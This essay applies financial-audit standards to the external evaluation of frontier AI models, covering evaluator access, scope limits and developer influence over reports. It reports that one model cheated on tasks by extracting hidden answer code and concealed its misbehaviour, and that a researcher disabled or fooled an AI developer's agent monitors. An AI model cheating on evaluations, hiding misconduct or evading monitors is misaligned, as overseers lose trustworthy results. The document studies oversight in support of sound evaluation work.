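
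Opening the warehouse the following year would not fully solve the problem, because the stock at the end of one year is used to work out the cost of the next year's sales. An unchecked stock figure can therefore affect two years' profits. ICAEW's *Limitation on the Scope of the Audit* (2021) describes an auditor who was appointed too late to attend a count, and shows how the missed count can lead to qualified opinions in each of the next two years. In the second year, only the previous year's figures, printed for comparison, are in doubt.

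### Narrow subjects and agreed-upon procedures

An audit can cover very little and still have no scope limitation. The PCAOB gives the example of a company that asks its auditor to report only on its balance sheet, not on its income or cash flows. If the auditor has access to all the information underlying the balance sheet and can carry out every necessary test, the engagement has a narrower aim, but its scope is not limited.

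Whether leaving something out is a scope limitation depends on what the report claims to cover. A wholesaler with four warehouses in the south and one in the north could hire an auditor to check only the southern stock. The auditor could give a clean conclusion without visiting the northern warehouse if the report were titled "Stock in the four southern warehouses". The same work would leave a serious gap in a report titled "The company's stock".

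A client can also ask for specific checks without an overall conclusion, which accountants call an agreed-upon procedures engagement. As the IAASB describes it, the practitioner and the client agree on a list of procedures, and the practitioner carries them out and reports the procedures and the findings. A practitioner might write, "We counted the sofas in the four southern warehouses and compared the totals with the stock ledger. In three warehouses they matched. In the fourth there were 12 fewer sofas than the ledger showed." The practitioner gives no opinion on whether the ledger is reliable, so readers have to draw their own conclusions, and the IAASB does not count the work as assurance. Regulators and lenders often ask for such reports because they want particular facts checked.

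Much AI testing resembles this. An evaluator might agree to run 500 published hacking tasks on a named version of a model, three times each, and report the scores. Such work is useful and honest even with very limited access. But the developer would mislead people if it then announced that outside experts had found the model safe, because the evaluator reported only scores.

### A scope with nothing bad in it

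The hardest case is when the audited party sets the scope to exclude its problems. Suppose the wholesaler's managers know that the northern warehouse is half empty. They hire an auditor to report on the other four warehouses, allow full access and answer every question. The auditor reports finding no errors and correctly states which warehouses the audit covered. Every sentence in the report is true, and ISA 705 does not apply because nobody withheld evidence the auditor needed for the conclusion.

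Auditors of full company accounts have some protection against a selective scope, since management can't leave out a warehouse just because it is embarrassing. For other subjects, the audited party may be free to choose what the auditor examines. ISAE 3000 addresses this by requiring the practitioner to decide, before accepting the work, whether the engagement has a "rational purpose", partly by considering whether it will leave out parts of the information, and why.

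In Chartered Accountants Worldwide's *The New Rational Purpose Requirement*, Pieter Conradie of the University of Pretoria applies this to company reports on social and environmental impact. Management usually set the scope of the assurance, and many academics complained that practitioners were lending credibility to one-sided reports. Many practitioners were uncomfortable with this, but feared that a client they turned away would find somebody less scrupulous. Conradie reads the requirement as a ban on accepting work when the practitioner suspects the scope omits relevant information. This seems stronger than the wording he quotes, which requires the practitioner to consider an exclusion and the reason for it. He observed in 2019 that practice had not changed much since the requirement took effect in 2015. By 2019, South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, had written guidance on applying it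 and was giving practitioners until the end of 2020 to prepare.

The auditor should ask why something has been excluded. The wholesaler might leave out the northern warehouse because another auditor is checking it, or because the report is for a bank that has lent money only against the southern stock. Neither reason would make the report misleading. But leaving the warehouse out because it is half empty would mislead readers who care about the company's stock as a whole. The auditor has to judge the reason early, with little time, and the managers may not give the real one. The rational purpose rule therefore works well when a scope looks odd, but poorly when the managers have a plausible excuse for it.

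A developer could do the same thing. Suppose its own tests show that a new model is poor at biology and alarmingly good at hacking, and it invites outsiders to test only the biology. Even if the evaluators got everything they asked for and published an accurate report, the public might still be misled about the model. As a partial defence, evaluators could ask the developer in writing whether it knows of serious concerns outside the agreed scope, and publish its answer or any refusal to answer. The developer could still lie, but its answer would be on record and could later be shown to be false.

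### Limited access in AI evaluation

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the model itself, information about it, and time. Access to the model ranges from "black-box", where the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs, to "white-box", where the evaluator can inspect all of the model's internal calculations and retrain it. "Grey-box" access lies between them and might include the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word, or permission to train the model further on the evaluator's own data.

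They propose three levels, each combining a type of model access with information about training, safeguards and the developer's own tests. The lowest, black-box access with minimal information, might be enough for a minor update. They suggest grey-box access with substantial information for a significant jump in ability, and white-box access with comprehensive information for a much larger jump or when the decision to release a model depends on the results.

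Whether a restriction counts as a scope limitation depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude. An evaluator who can only use an API can truthfully report that a model failed 500 hacking tasks. Concluding that the model cannot hack is much harder, because a different prompt, better tools or some extra training might bring out the skill, and nobody can try every input. Charnock and colleagues add that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular input sets off.

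In three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests and look for obvious faults, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat ones that failed. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week in 2025. If the developer chooses both the day testing starts and the day the model comes out, a short test window is closer to a limitation imposed by management than to one of timing, as when an auditor arrives after the stock count. An evaluator following ISA 705 would ask for more time, and would report any gap in the evidence that the lack of time had left.

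If the developer withholds the model's raw chain of thought, a low score becomes hard to interpret, because the chain of thought can help evaluators tell whether the model was unable to do the task, refused, or held back. Although only one type of evidence is missing, the gap could be pervasive because it could cast doubt on every score in the report.

Lack of access to a developer's internal systems matters a great deal for claims about how the developer behaves, and less for claims about what a model can do. An evaluator who sees only the model can't tell whether staff follow the company's safety framework. Sometimes the developer offers a statement instead of access. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI once assured METR that the evaluator's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such a statement is worth having, but if the evaluator cannot see the results behind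 it, it is weak evidence because it rests on the audited party's word.

An evaluator could follow most of ISA 705's steps without belonging to any profession. It could ask for the access, write to the developer's board if refused, look for other evidence, and state the gap alongside its conclusion. In a qualified conclusion, it might write that the model showed no dangerous skill in biology on the tests described, except that the evaluator could not see the model's reasoning and so cannot rule out that the model was holding back. Following ISA 210, an evaluator might also refuse to call the work a safety evaluation if the proposed terms could never support a conclusion about safety, and offer to report test scores instead.

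Withdrawal does not work as well for AI evaluations. When a company's auditor withdraws, the company may be left without an audit that the law requires, and a regulator may ask why. A developer that loses a voluntary evaluator can usually release the model anyway, and the public may never learn of the withdrawal. For most AI evaluations today, publishing a report that explains why the evaluator could not reach a conclusion would probably do more good than withdrawing. That could change for the audits that Illinois will require from 2028, because the developer will need the auditor's report.

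### How much access is enough

Few studies have measured how much an evaluator loses by having less access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, did so for three audit tasks. For each task, they trained a "probe", a small neural network that does the auditor's job, and varied its access to the target model, the number of examples it had and its size, which stood in for the auditor's computing power.

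The first task was to measure a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Across 1,650 small models, seeing the internal calculations reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Asking more questions reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was large enough to use the answers. This makes sense because anyone who collects enough of a model's outputs can calculate its fairness gap.

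The second task was to catch a developer who secretly returns the model's answer to a different input from the one the auditor submitted. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When the probe was given only the model's final yes-or-no prediction, it stayed at about 0.5, regardless of its size or the number of examples. Giving it the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, and giving it some of the internal layers (the successive stages of the model's calculation) added more. An auditor with only the final predictions could therefore not have noticed this kind of cheating.

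The third task was to detect lies by four language models with between 24 billion and 72 billion parameters. Probes given only the text and word probabilities averaged 0.90 on the same scale with 3,000 example conversations. Probes also given one internal layer averaged 0.92 with only 100 examples and 0.98 with 3,000. Adding more layers improved the results very little. Results varied between models, and for one of them, Mistral, extra examples could make up for the lack of access to internal layers.

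These figures are for the kind of lie the probes were trained on, in which a prompt told the model to deceive. When Goyal and colleagues tried the probes on other kinds of lies, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. More training examples often made the results slightly worse, and more access did the same for one kind of lie, perhaps because the probes had learned the peculiarities of their training examples. An auditor with full access can therefore still end up with a lie detector that works well on the kind of lie it was trained on but poorly on the lies the audit needs to catch.

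The study is too preliminary to set access requirements. The models in the first two tasks were tiny, the lies came from a standard test set, and a better probe might do more with the same access. The study also did not test access to documents, logs or staff, which matter more when investigating a company's conduct. METR's 2026 examination of OpenAI's agents, which was limited to seven questions agreed in advance, was an investigation of this kind. But the study supports the way accountants think about scope. Black-box access may be enough for one conclusion and useless for another, so a demand for "full access" and a developer's assurance that API access is enough are both too crude.

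### When the developer has a good reason

Developers have serious reasons to restrict access. A model's word probabilities can reveal details of its design, and deeper access could help someone reconstruct parts of the model or even steal its weights. Criminals could use leaked notes on how to get past a safety filter. An evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. Supervising visitors takes staff time, and a long evaluation can delay a release or describe an outdated version of the model.

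Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks. A developer can keep the weights on its own computers and offer some grey-box and white-box tools through an API, or it can let evaluators work in its offices. Other industries use temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and confidentiality agreements. Some more ambitious technical solutions would let an evaluator run checks on data without seeing it, but they are still too slow or awkward to rely on at scale. So developers can't dismiss every request on security grounds, but some of their refusals will be reasonable.

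Under ISA 705, the choice between a qualified opinion and a disclaimer depends on how much could be wrong, not on why the evidence is missing. If a flood had destroyed the stock and records in the £70 million warehouse before anyone could check them, nobody would blame management, but the auditor would still have to disclaim an opinion if there was no other evidence. The cause does affect whether the auditor must ask management to lift a restriction, whether to suspect fraud and, in the United States, how readily to disclaim.

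A developer that refuses to share its weights for fear of theft may be acting responsibly, and an evaluator can say so in the report. But the evaluator still can't conclude that the model has no hidden dangerous abilities if only examining the weights could have shown this. The developer could instead make a narrower claim, for example that a named team spent 200 hours attacking the model through its API and did not get past the safeguards. An evaluator could check that claim in full without seeing the weights.

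## Influence on the auditor and on the report

An auditor who has seen all the evidence can still come under pressure over what to write. Influence is improper when the audited party tries to change the auditor's conclusion by means other than evidence or honest argument, such as a threat, a favour or a lie. Ordinary cooperation can also change the conclusion. If the dairy manager produces a calibration certificate showing that the inspector's thermometer reads three degrees high, the inspector should correct the report. If the manager says instead that the dairy may hire somebody else next year, the inspector has a reason to worry about losing work but no new evidence about the cold room's temperature.

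### The US rule on influencing auditors

After Enron's collapse, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to write a rule against improper influence on auditors. Rule 13b2-2(b), in force since June 2003, bars a company's officers and directors, and anyone acting under their direction, from coercing, manipulating, misleading or fraudulently influencing the auditor of accounts that the company has to file with the SEC. They break the rule if they knew, or should have known, that their conduct, if successful, could make the accounts materially misleading.

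Suppose the finance director of the furniture wholesaler wants to hide that the northern warehouse is half empty. The director could coerce the auditor by threatening to cancel the audit if the auditor objects to the stock figure. The director could manipulate the auditor by having staff drive sofas north overnight from a warehouse the auditor has already counted, so that the auditor counts them twice. The director could mislead the auditor by persuading a friendly customer to confirm a debt that does not exist, or fraudulently influence the auditor by offering the audit partner a well-paid job in return for a clean opinion.

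The verbs overlap, and the SEC's *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits* (2003), the release that adopted the rule, does not sharply distinguish them. Its examples include supplying a misleading legal analysis and trying to remove an audit partner who objects to the accounts. In some circumstances, putting the auditor under undue time pressure or handing over information late could also count. The rule covers failed attempts, and it applies to customers, suppliers and lawyers who help at a director's bidding.

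The word "fraudulently" applies only to "influence", so a director can break the rule by carelessly misleading an auditor. The SEC chose this low threshold deliberately. In its example, an officer who has stolen from the company bullies the auditor into skipping a test. The officer may want to hide the theft without intending to falsify the accounts, but should realise that they could end up wrong.

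Some commenters on the draft rule feared that it would discourage frank discussion with auditors. The SEC replied that it did not intend to punish honest and reasonable mistakes, or people who actively debate accounting questions. It also accepted that companies have legitimate reasons to replace auditors. A finance director may therefore argue that the company's sofas are worth more than the auditor thinks, but may not tell the auditor that next year's fee depends on the answer.

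The rule protects only the audit or review of financial statements. If an AI developer sold shares to the public, its directors would have to follow the rule when dealing with its financial auditor, but the rule would not protect an outside evaluator testing the developer's models.

### Threats of dismissal and shopping for an opinion

IESBA's examples of intimidation include threats of dismissal, but also an accountant who feels pressure to agree with a client because the client knows more about the subject. AI evaluators are probably often in that position. When a model's developers insist that an alarming result comes from a faulty test, they may be right, and the evaluator may have no quick way to check. But an evaluator who simply gives in is presenting the developer's opinion as its own.

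A company can also look for a second auditor who will accept what the first would not, which is called opinion shopping. The SEC's rule covers the blatant form, in which a director offers a firm the audit only if it approves accounts that break the accounting rules or skips tests that the auditing standards require. It is much harder to catch a company that interviews three firms, describes its inventory problem in general terms and hires the one that sounds least concerned, because nobody has stated a condition.

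Other SEC rules make this kind of shopping easier to notice. A listed company that changes auditors must announce the change, disclose recent disagreements with the old auditor, and ask that auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. No equivalent rules cover voluntary AI evaluations, so a developer can replace an evaluator without publicly disclosing any disagreement with it.

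### Checking a draft and approving it

Auditors normally let the audited party see a draft, because it knows its own business and can catch mistakes. This is harmless as long as the auditor decides what to do with the comments. Suppose a developer sends back four comments on an evaluator's draft:

1. The evaluator tested the version of 3 June, not 13 June.
2. Page 4 explains how to get past the safety filter.
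3. "Serious" is too strong a word for a failure in 2 runs out of 500.
4. The developer cannot agree to the conclusion that the model is not ready for release.

The evaluator should check the date against its own records and correct it if it is wrong. It should probably cut the instructions on page 4, provided readers can still understand the finding. The third comment is an argument, which the evaluator may accept or reject. Whether the fourth is acceptable depends on the contract. If the contract lets the developer stop publication, the evaluator needs the developer's approval for the conclusion. Otherwise, the developer has only stated an opinion.

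Confidentiality is harder to handle, because a reasonable request can remove the evidence for a finding from the report. An evaluator might conclude that a developer's monitoring is weak because it missed 30 of 40 known incidents. If the developer has both numbers removed as confidential, the report still states the conclusion, but readers can't judge it and the developer can call it unsupported. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI systems, uses the term "evidence-laundering" for a report whose conclusion rests on facts it does not state. He does not mean it as an insult, since such a report can inform the public without exposing commercial secrets. But readers must take more on trust, so it matters more whether the developer could influence the wording.

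Under GAO's Yellow Book, auditors of US government programmes must obtain the views of the officials responsible for the programme and report them along with the findings. Suppose auditors find that an agency missed 40 of its 100 required safety inspections, and the agency replies that it carried out 15 of those 40 but lost the paperwork. If the agency can show this, the auditors correct the figure to 25. If it can't, they keep the 40, report the agency's reply and explain why they disagree. If the agency refuses to comment or takes too long, the auditors can publish the report without its views and state that it gave none.

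If auditors must leave out confidential material, the Yellow Book requires them to disclose that they have omitted something and why. They should consider whether the omission could distort the results or conceal wrongdoing, and reword the report if readers might otherwise draw the wrong conclusion. They can put the sensitive details in a separate report for people entitled to see them.

Some AI evaluators have negotiated similar terms. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the evaluator Apollo Research agreed to let OpenAI redact confidential material, but not remove a finding for being unfavourable. Under the agreement, Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its report.

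### The Meta election studies

A large collaboration between academics and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, tested many of these safeguards in practice. It began in 2020 to study how the platforms affected Americans during that year's presidential election. In one experiment on the platforms, some people stopped using Facebook or Instagram for a while. In another, people saw posts in chronological order instead of the order chosen by Meta's algorithm. The first four of a planned 17 papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023.

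The academics had the final say over the studies' design, the interpretation of the results and the framing of the papers. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company. They hired their own public relations firm and refused to meet Meta's. They registered their analysis plans in advance, which made it harder for either side to change the questions after seeing the results. Meta could still refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds, and it did not let the academics test new platform features of their own.

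The project also had an official observer, Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. He sat in on about 350 online meetings, conducted 41 interviews and read the emails, drafts and governing documents. In *Science* in 2023, he concluded that the research was rigorous and trustworthy, but he described the arrangement as "independence by permission from Meta" and said it should not be a model for other collaborations.

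Wagner explained this judgment in an interview with Hendrix, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (2023). The academics never had the raw data on individual users. They could check the code and watch Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen, but they could not work on the data on their own machines as they normally would. They could have had the raw data by becoming temporary employees of Meta, but they would then have lost their financial independence.

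The academics also depended on Meta's staff to tell them what was possible. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer anything. One team asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher said that Meta could have provided network data. When an academic protested, the researcher explained that a different kind of network data was being used for another paper. Wagner told Hendrix that he could not tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding.

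Meta's influence on the order of the papers was just as hard to judge. Its researchers suggested finishing the platform experiments first, and told Wagner that these papers were the least likely to show large effects. The academics agreed, and many early headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for political division. The advice may have been meant to protect Meta's reputation, but an honest colleague could have given it too, because experiments are quicker to analyse than studies that combine several sets of data, and leading journals like them for their ability to establish cause and effect.

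Wagner accepts much of the academics' case. They could not have run these experiments without Meta, and he saw Meta's researchers argue openly about methods and then accept the academics' decisions. Meta also wanted to release a statement by its executive Nick Clegg before the papers came out, but held it back after the project's academic leaders, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, objected strongly. When the statement appeared, both *Science* and Wagner thought it claimed more than the papers showed.

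In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued in *Science* that Meta had changed its ordinary algorithm during the experiment on the order of posts. Emergency measures around the election had reduced the amount of untrustworthy news in the ordinary feed. The comparison with a feed in time order may therefore have made the algorithm look better than it would have at other times. The original researchers stood by their study, which had measured the feed Facebook was running at the time. Both sides could be right, since the result could be accurate for the autumn of 2020 but misleading about other years. The academics controlled the study's design and wording, but Meta could change the product they were studying at any time.

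### METR's agreements with developers

METR has been unusually open about how much control developers have over its reports. Its August 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 included a note on independence, which disclosed that OpenAI had reviewed the text. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what METR had redacted: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. That November, METR published almost the same note with its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

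The terms had hardly changed by June 2026, when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post. The two organisations informally agreed that OpenAI would look only for confidential material, and METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone. METR could also publish anything that relied only on public information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on.

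OpenAI's right to block conclusions mattered because METR could not draw a clear conclusion from its own main test. The test estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the answer. METR estimated Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and considered neither figure robust. METR relied instead on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other models. If those scores were not public, OpenAI could have blocked that conclusion.

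In the published report, METR wrote that it had detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same harness, and that Sol had concealed misbehaviour. OpenAI approved the post anyway, which is some evidence that it kept to the informal understanding. However, METR also concluded that Sol did not reach the critical danger level in OpenAI's safety framework. The opposite conclusion would have been a harder test of OpenAI's restraint.

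METR used different terms for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence it could disclose. METR said the companies had no editorial control over the public report, but the terms let a company withdraw without readers learning that it had taken part.

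Silent withdrawal can mislead readers in the same way as an audit that leaves out the half-empty warehouse. Suppose five companies join such an exercise, the evaluator finds a serious problem at one of them, and that company leaves. The published report accurately describes the other four as sound, so readers may wrongly conclude that the whole industry is sound. The option to leave silently probably makes companies more willing to join, which helps when nobody can compel them. The evaluator could keep most of that benefit and still warn readers by publishing how many companies started and how many finished.

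### The dismissals at OpenAI

A developer can also influence an examination through its own staff, who often know which questions an outsider should ask. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed publicly challenged the company's reasons. They were Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Balesni had worked on OpenAI's side of the same investigation. A later section covers the METR and Redwood report, which also contains redactions.

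Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said he was told that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. Wang, by contrast, said that OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email, which she could still access because of earlier work.

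OpenAI denied that it had punished anyone for raising safety concerns. It told NPR that the three safety researchers it fired had all broken its policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). The company also said its investigation had found a breach of trust that the three had not mentioned in their public letter (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*). It did not describe the breach, and METR declined to comment.

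The public evidence does not show which account is right. An employer may dismiss someone for giving an auditor documents without permission if the employee had another way to provide them. An employer could also use a confidentiality rule as a pretext. The effect on other staff may be similar either way if they don't know what is allowed. CNBC reported that Balesni wrote in his posts that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He is a party to the dispute, so this is weak evidence of how most of them felt.

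In a letter quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would help whoever is right about the dismissals, because staff would know what they could share and OpenAI could more easily show that a real breach had occurred. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

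Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, including METR and Apollo, whose staff would examine its safety work from the inside. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo's assessors may talk to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that no standards for such work exist yet. The procedure protects secrets, but employees can't use it to report a problem without OpenAI knowing.

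### Does an unused veto matter?

One argument against letting a developer veto an evaluator's conclusions is that the veto can affect a report before anyone reads the draft. An evaluator choosing between "the model hides its misconduct" and "we saw some signs of concealment" may prefer the milder version if the stronger one has to get past the developer's lawyers. The lawyers then have nothing to remove, and the evaluator can truthfully state that their review changed nothing. According to METR, OpenAI could block some conclusions of the Sol evaluation and blocked none, but critics of such arrangements can reply that this does not show the veto was harmless. There is no evidence that METR softened its conclusions, though an evaluator might do so without noticing.

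The other reply is that readers cannot conclude from a lack of complaints that the veto went unused. If a developer had blocked an evaluator's conclusion, the confidentiality agreement might also have stopped the evaluator from revealing it. This is a problem of independence in appearance, even if the evaluator's independence of mind is intact.

METR concedes much of this, so it tells readers not to mistake its work for formal oversight. It argues that developers should be able to share technical details in confidence, and that evaluators can learn how to do this work without waiting for a formal arrangement. METR calls this "prototyping" and considers the Sol evaluation an excellent step forward.

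The Frontier Risk Report gives that defence some support. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that watches its AI agents for severe misbehaviour, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). The researcher also found that the monitors would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so it would be very hard for current models to do the same. METR could hardly have learned this from outside the company, and it published both the embarrassing and the reassuring findings. But Anthropic chose to let the researcher in, and under the report's terms the company could have withdrawn without the public learning that it had taken part.

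## Evidence and instruments that come from the audited party

Even an auditor under no pressure has to get most of the evidence from the audited party. The dairy's temperatures are in its own logger, and the furniture wholesaler's stock figures are in its own computer. An auditor who refused to use either would have very little to examine. The accounting rules therefore let auditors use a client's records and systems, but only after testing whether they are good enough for the purpose.

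### The rule on client-produced information

ISA 500 sets the international rule, which IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023) reproduces for Ireland. When auditors use "information produced by the entity", meaning evidence that the audited party generated, they must evaluate whether it is reliable enough for their purposes. Where necessary, this includes getting evidence that the information is accurate and complete, and judging whether it is precise and detailed enough. Under the US rule, PCAOB's *AS 1105*, auditors should test either the accuracy and completeness of the information or the company's controls over them.

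A dairy inspector who takes the first option might put a second thermometer in the cold store and compare its readings with the logger's. An inspector who takes the second would find out how the dairy calibrates the logger, who can alter its readings and whether the software flags gaps. Testing controls is often more practical when there is a lot of data, and a logger that takes a reading every ten minutes produces more than 52,000 a year. The data must also be detailed enough, because monthly averages could be accurate and complete and still hide four nights at 9 °C.

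A client may also give the auditor documents that somebody else wrote. Suppose a customer emails the wholesaler an order for 20 sofas, and the wholesaler changes it to 200 before forwarding it to the auditor. The PCAOB (2024) adopted a rule for such files in a set of amendments on technology. The auditor should find out where the company got the file and how it handled it, and then either test whether the company changed it or test the controls over receiving and storing it. The rule applies to financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2025), which represents US audit firms, wrote that some of its members worried about their ability to comply. The PCAOB then issued a policy statement on the rule, and its staff published examples.

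In August 2026, the IAASB (2026) proposed a revised ISA 500 with stronger requirements for judging whether information is relevant and reliable. It chose general principles over rules for particular technologies because it thinks principles will cope better with rapid change. Comments are open until 15 December 2026, and the IAASB aims to have a final text in the last quarter of 2027 (*Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027*, 2026). Auditors follow the current version until the new one takes effect.

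### Checking records and software

Suppose the wholesaler's computer is meant to value stock at cost and halve the value of anything more than a year old. The auditor can export the stock list, apply the same rule with their own software and compare the totals. The PCAOB uses "recalculation" for checking the arithmetic and "reperformance" for independently repeating a procedure that the company's staff performed. If the wholesaler's program wrongly waits two years before halving the value, the totals will differ. But if the list includes 500 sofas that do not exist, both programs will value them and the totals will match.

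The auditor can also feed the program test data, which are invented entries with known correct answers. A sofa bought 13 months ago for £1,000 should come out at £500, and one bought 11 months ago should stay at £1,000. The program should reject an entry for minus three sofas. The safest approach is to test a copy of the system, which keeps the invented entries out of the accounts. Test data can expose a fault without the auditor reading the program's code, but the result covers only the inputs the auditor tried and the version the client supplied. A dishonest client could write a program that handles obvious test entries correctly and real ones differently.

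Neither method establishes whether the records match what happened. To check that, the auditor has to compare the records with evidence from outside them, and the starting point determines what the comparison tests. Looking for the real item behind an entry in the records tests existence, while starting with an outside source and looking for each item in the records tests completeness, which is whether the records include everything they should.

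Suppose the wholesaler's log lists 800 faulty sofas returned last year. Customers brought some back themselves, and a haulage firm collected the rest. The auditor picks 50 entries from the log and finds a customer's letter for each one. This is good evidence that the logged returns happened, but it does not show whether the wholesaler left any out. Checking all 800 entries would not help, because a missing return is not in the log.

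The auditor then gets the haulage firm's own records, which show 600 collections. The totals don't reveal a problem, since 800 is more than 600. The auditor picks 60 of the 600 collections at random and finds only 45 of them in the log, so 25% of the sample is missing. If the sample is typical, the log omits about 150 of the 600 collections, with a 95% range of roughly 90 to 210. Even if the log omitted only 30 of the 600, a sample of this size would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them.

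The auditor should get the list directly from the haulage firm, because the wholesaler could remove the same returns from any copy it handled. The 15 missing returns may have an innocent explanation, such as mistyped order numbers. The PCAOB says that asking staff is not enough evidence by itself, and that when two sources disagree, auditors should do the work needed to resolve the matter and consider what else in the audit it affects. An evaluator could test a developer's log of safety incidents the same way, by taking complaints that outsiders sent to the company and looking for each one in the log.

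### Internal auditors and management's experts

Many large companies employ internal auditors, who check the company's figures and operations for its managers and board. ISA 610, the international standard on using internal auditors' work, lets the outside auditor rely on some of their work, but only after judging that they are competent, work systematically, and hold a position in the company that protects their objectivity. For instance, the objectivity of internal auditors who answer to the board is better protected than that of those who answer to the finance director whose figures they check.

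Even excellent internal auditors are not independent, because they work for the company. So the outside auditor must repeat some of their work, and must do more of the audit directly where the risk of error is high or the question calls for judgment. If the wholesaler's internal auditors had counted the sofas in every warehouse, the outside auditor might recount a few aisles and accept the other totals, but would not let them decide how much the damaged sofas were worth. The outside auditor is still solely responsible for the audit opinion.

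A management's expert is a specialist in a field other than accounting or auditing whose work the company uses to prepare its accounts. Suppose the wholesaler hires a dealer to value its antique furniture. Under ISA 500, the auditor must evaluate the dealer's competence, capabilities and objectivity, understand what the dealer did, and judge whether the valuation is suitable evidence. The more important the valuation is to the audit, the further the auditor goes. The PCAOB also tells auditors to test any company data the expert used and to evaluate the expert's methods and significant assumptions. If the dealer worked from the wholesaler's list of antiques, an honest and skilful valuation could still include a cabinet the wholesaler sold last year. The PCAOB requires more persuasive evidence when the company has more power to influence the expert.

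An expert's work can be more or less reliable depending on who it is for. IAASA gives the example of a firm that publishes general information about property prices and also values a particular company's buildings for a fee. IAASA treats the published prices as external information because they suit a wide range of users and one company is less likely to have influenced them. It treats the commissioned valuation as the work of a management's expert. By analogy, an evaluator should be more careful with a safety report that a developer commissioned about its own model than with a general study by the same specialists.

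### Relying on technology and reviewing one's own systems

IESBA has also revised its ethics code to deal with technology. According to FM magazine's *IESBA issues code revisions to incorporate growing digitisation*, the changes apply to audits of periods that begin on or after 15 December 2024. *IESBA revises Code of Ethics to respond to transformative effects of technology*, from the Scottish accountants' institute ICAS, explains that accountants must use professional judgment before relying on a technology's output, whether their own organisation or someone else developed it. They may face a self-interest threat if they neither understand the technology well enough to use and explain it nor have access to an expert who does. For example, an auditor who uses a program to pick out suspicious payments should be able to explain why it suits the task.

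An auditor faces a self-review threat if their own firm used its expertise to design the technology. APESB's *Summary of proposed Technology-related Revisions* (2022), from the Australian ethics board, gives the example of a firm that installs accounting software for an audit client. Similarly, if the auditor's firm had installed the wholesaler's stock system, the auditor might be reluctant to report that the system miscounted sofas. The summary also lists hosting an audit client's data as a service that gives the firm a management responsibility. IESBA and APESB's *Practical Guidance for Auditors in Technology-Related Scenarios* (2023) confirms that audit firms may not take on such responsibilities, including through certain IT services.

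The self-review rule does not apply to a system the client built, so the auditor has to rely mainly on the evidence rules and the practical checks above.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Those checks work best if a system behaves the same way during a test as it does at other times. Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently during tests. *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018), by the Office of Inspector General of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), describes how the cars passed the agency's official tests.

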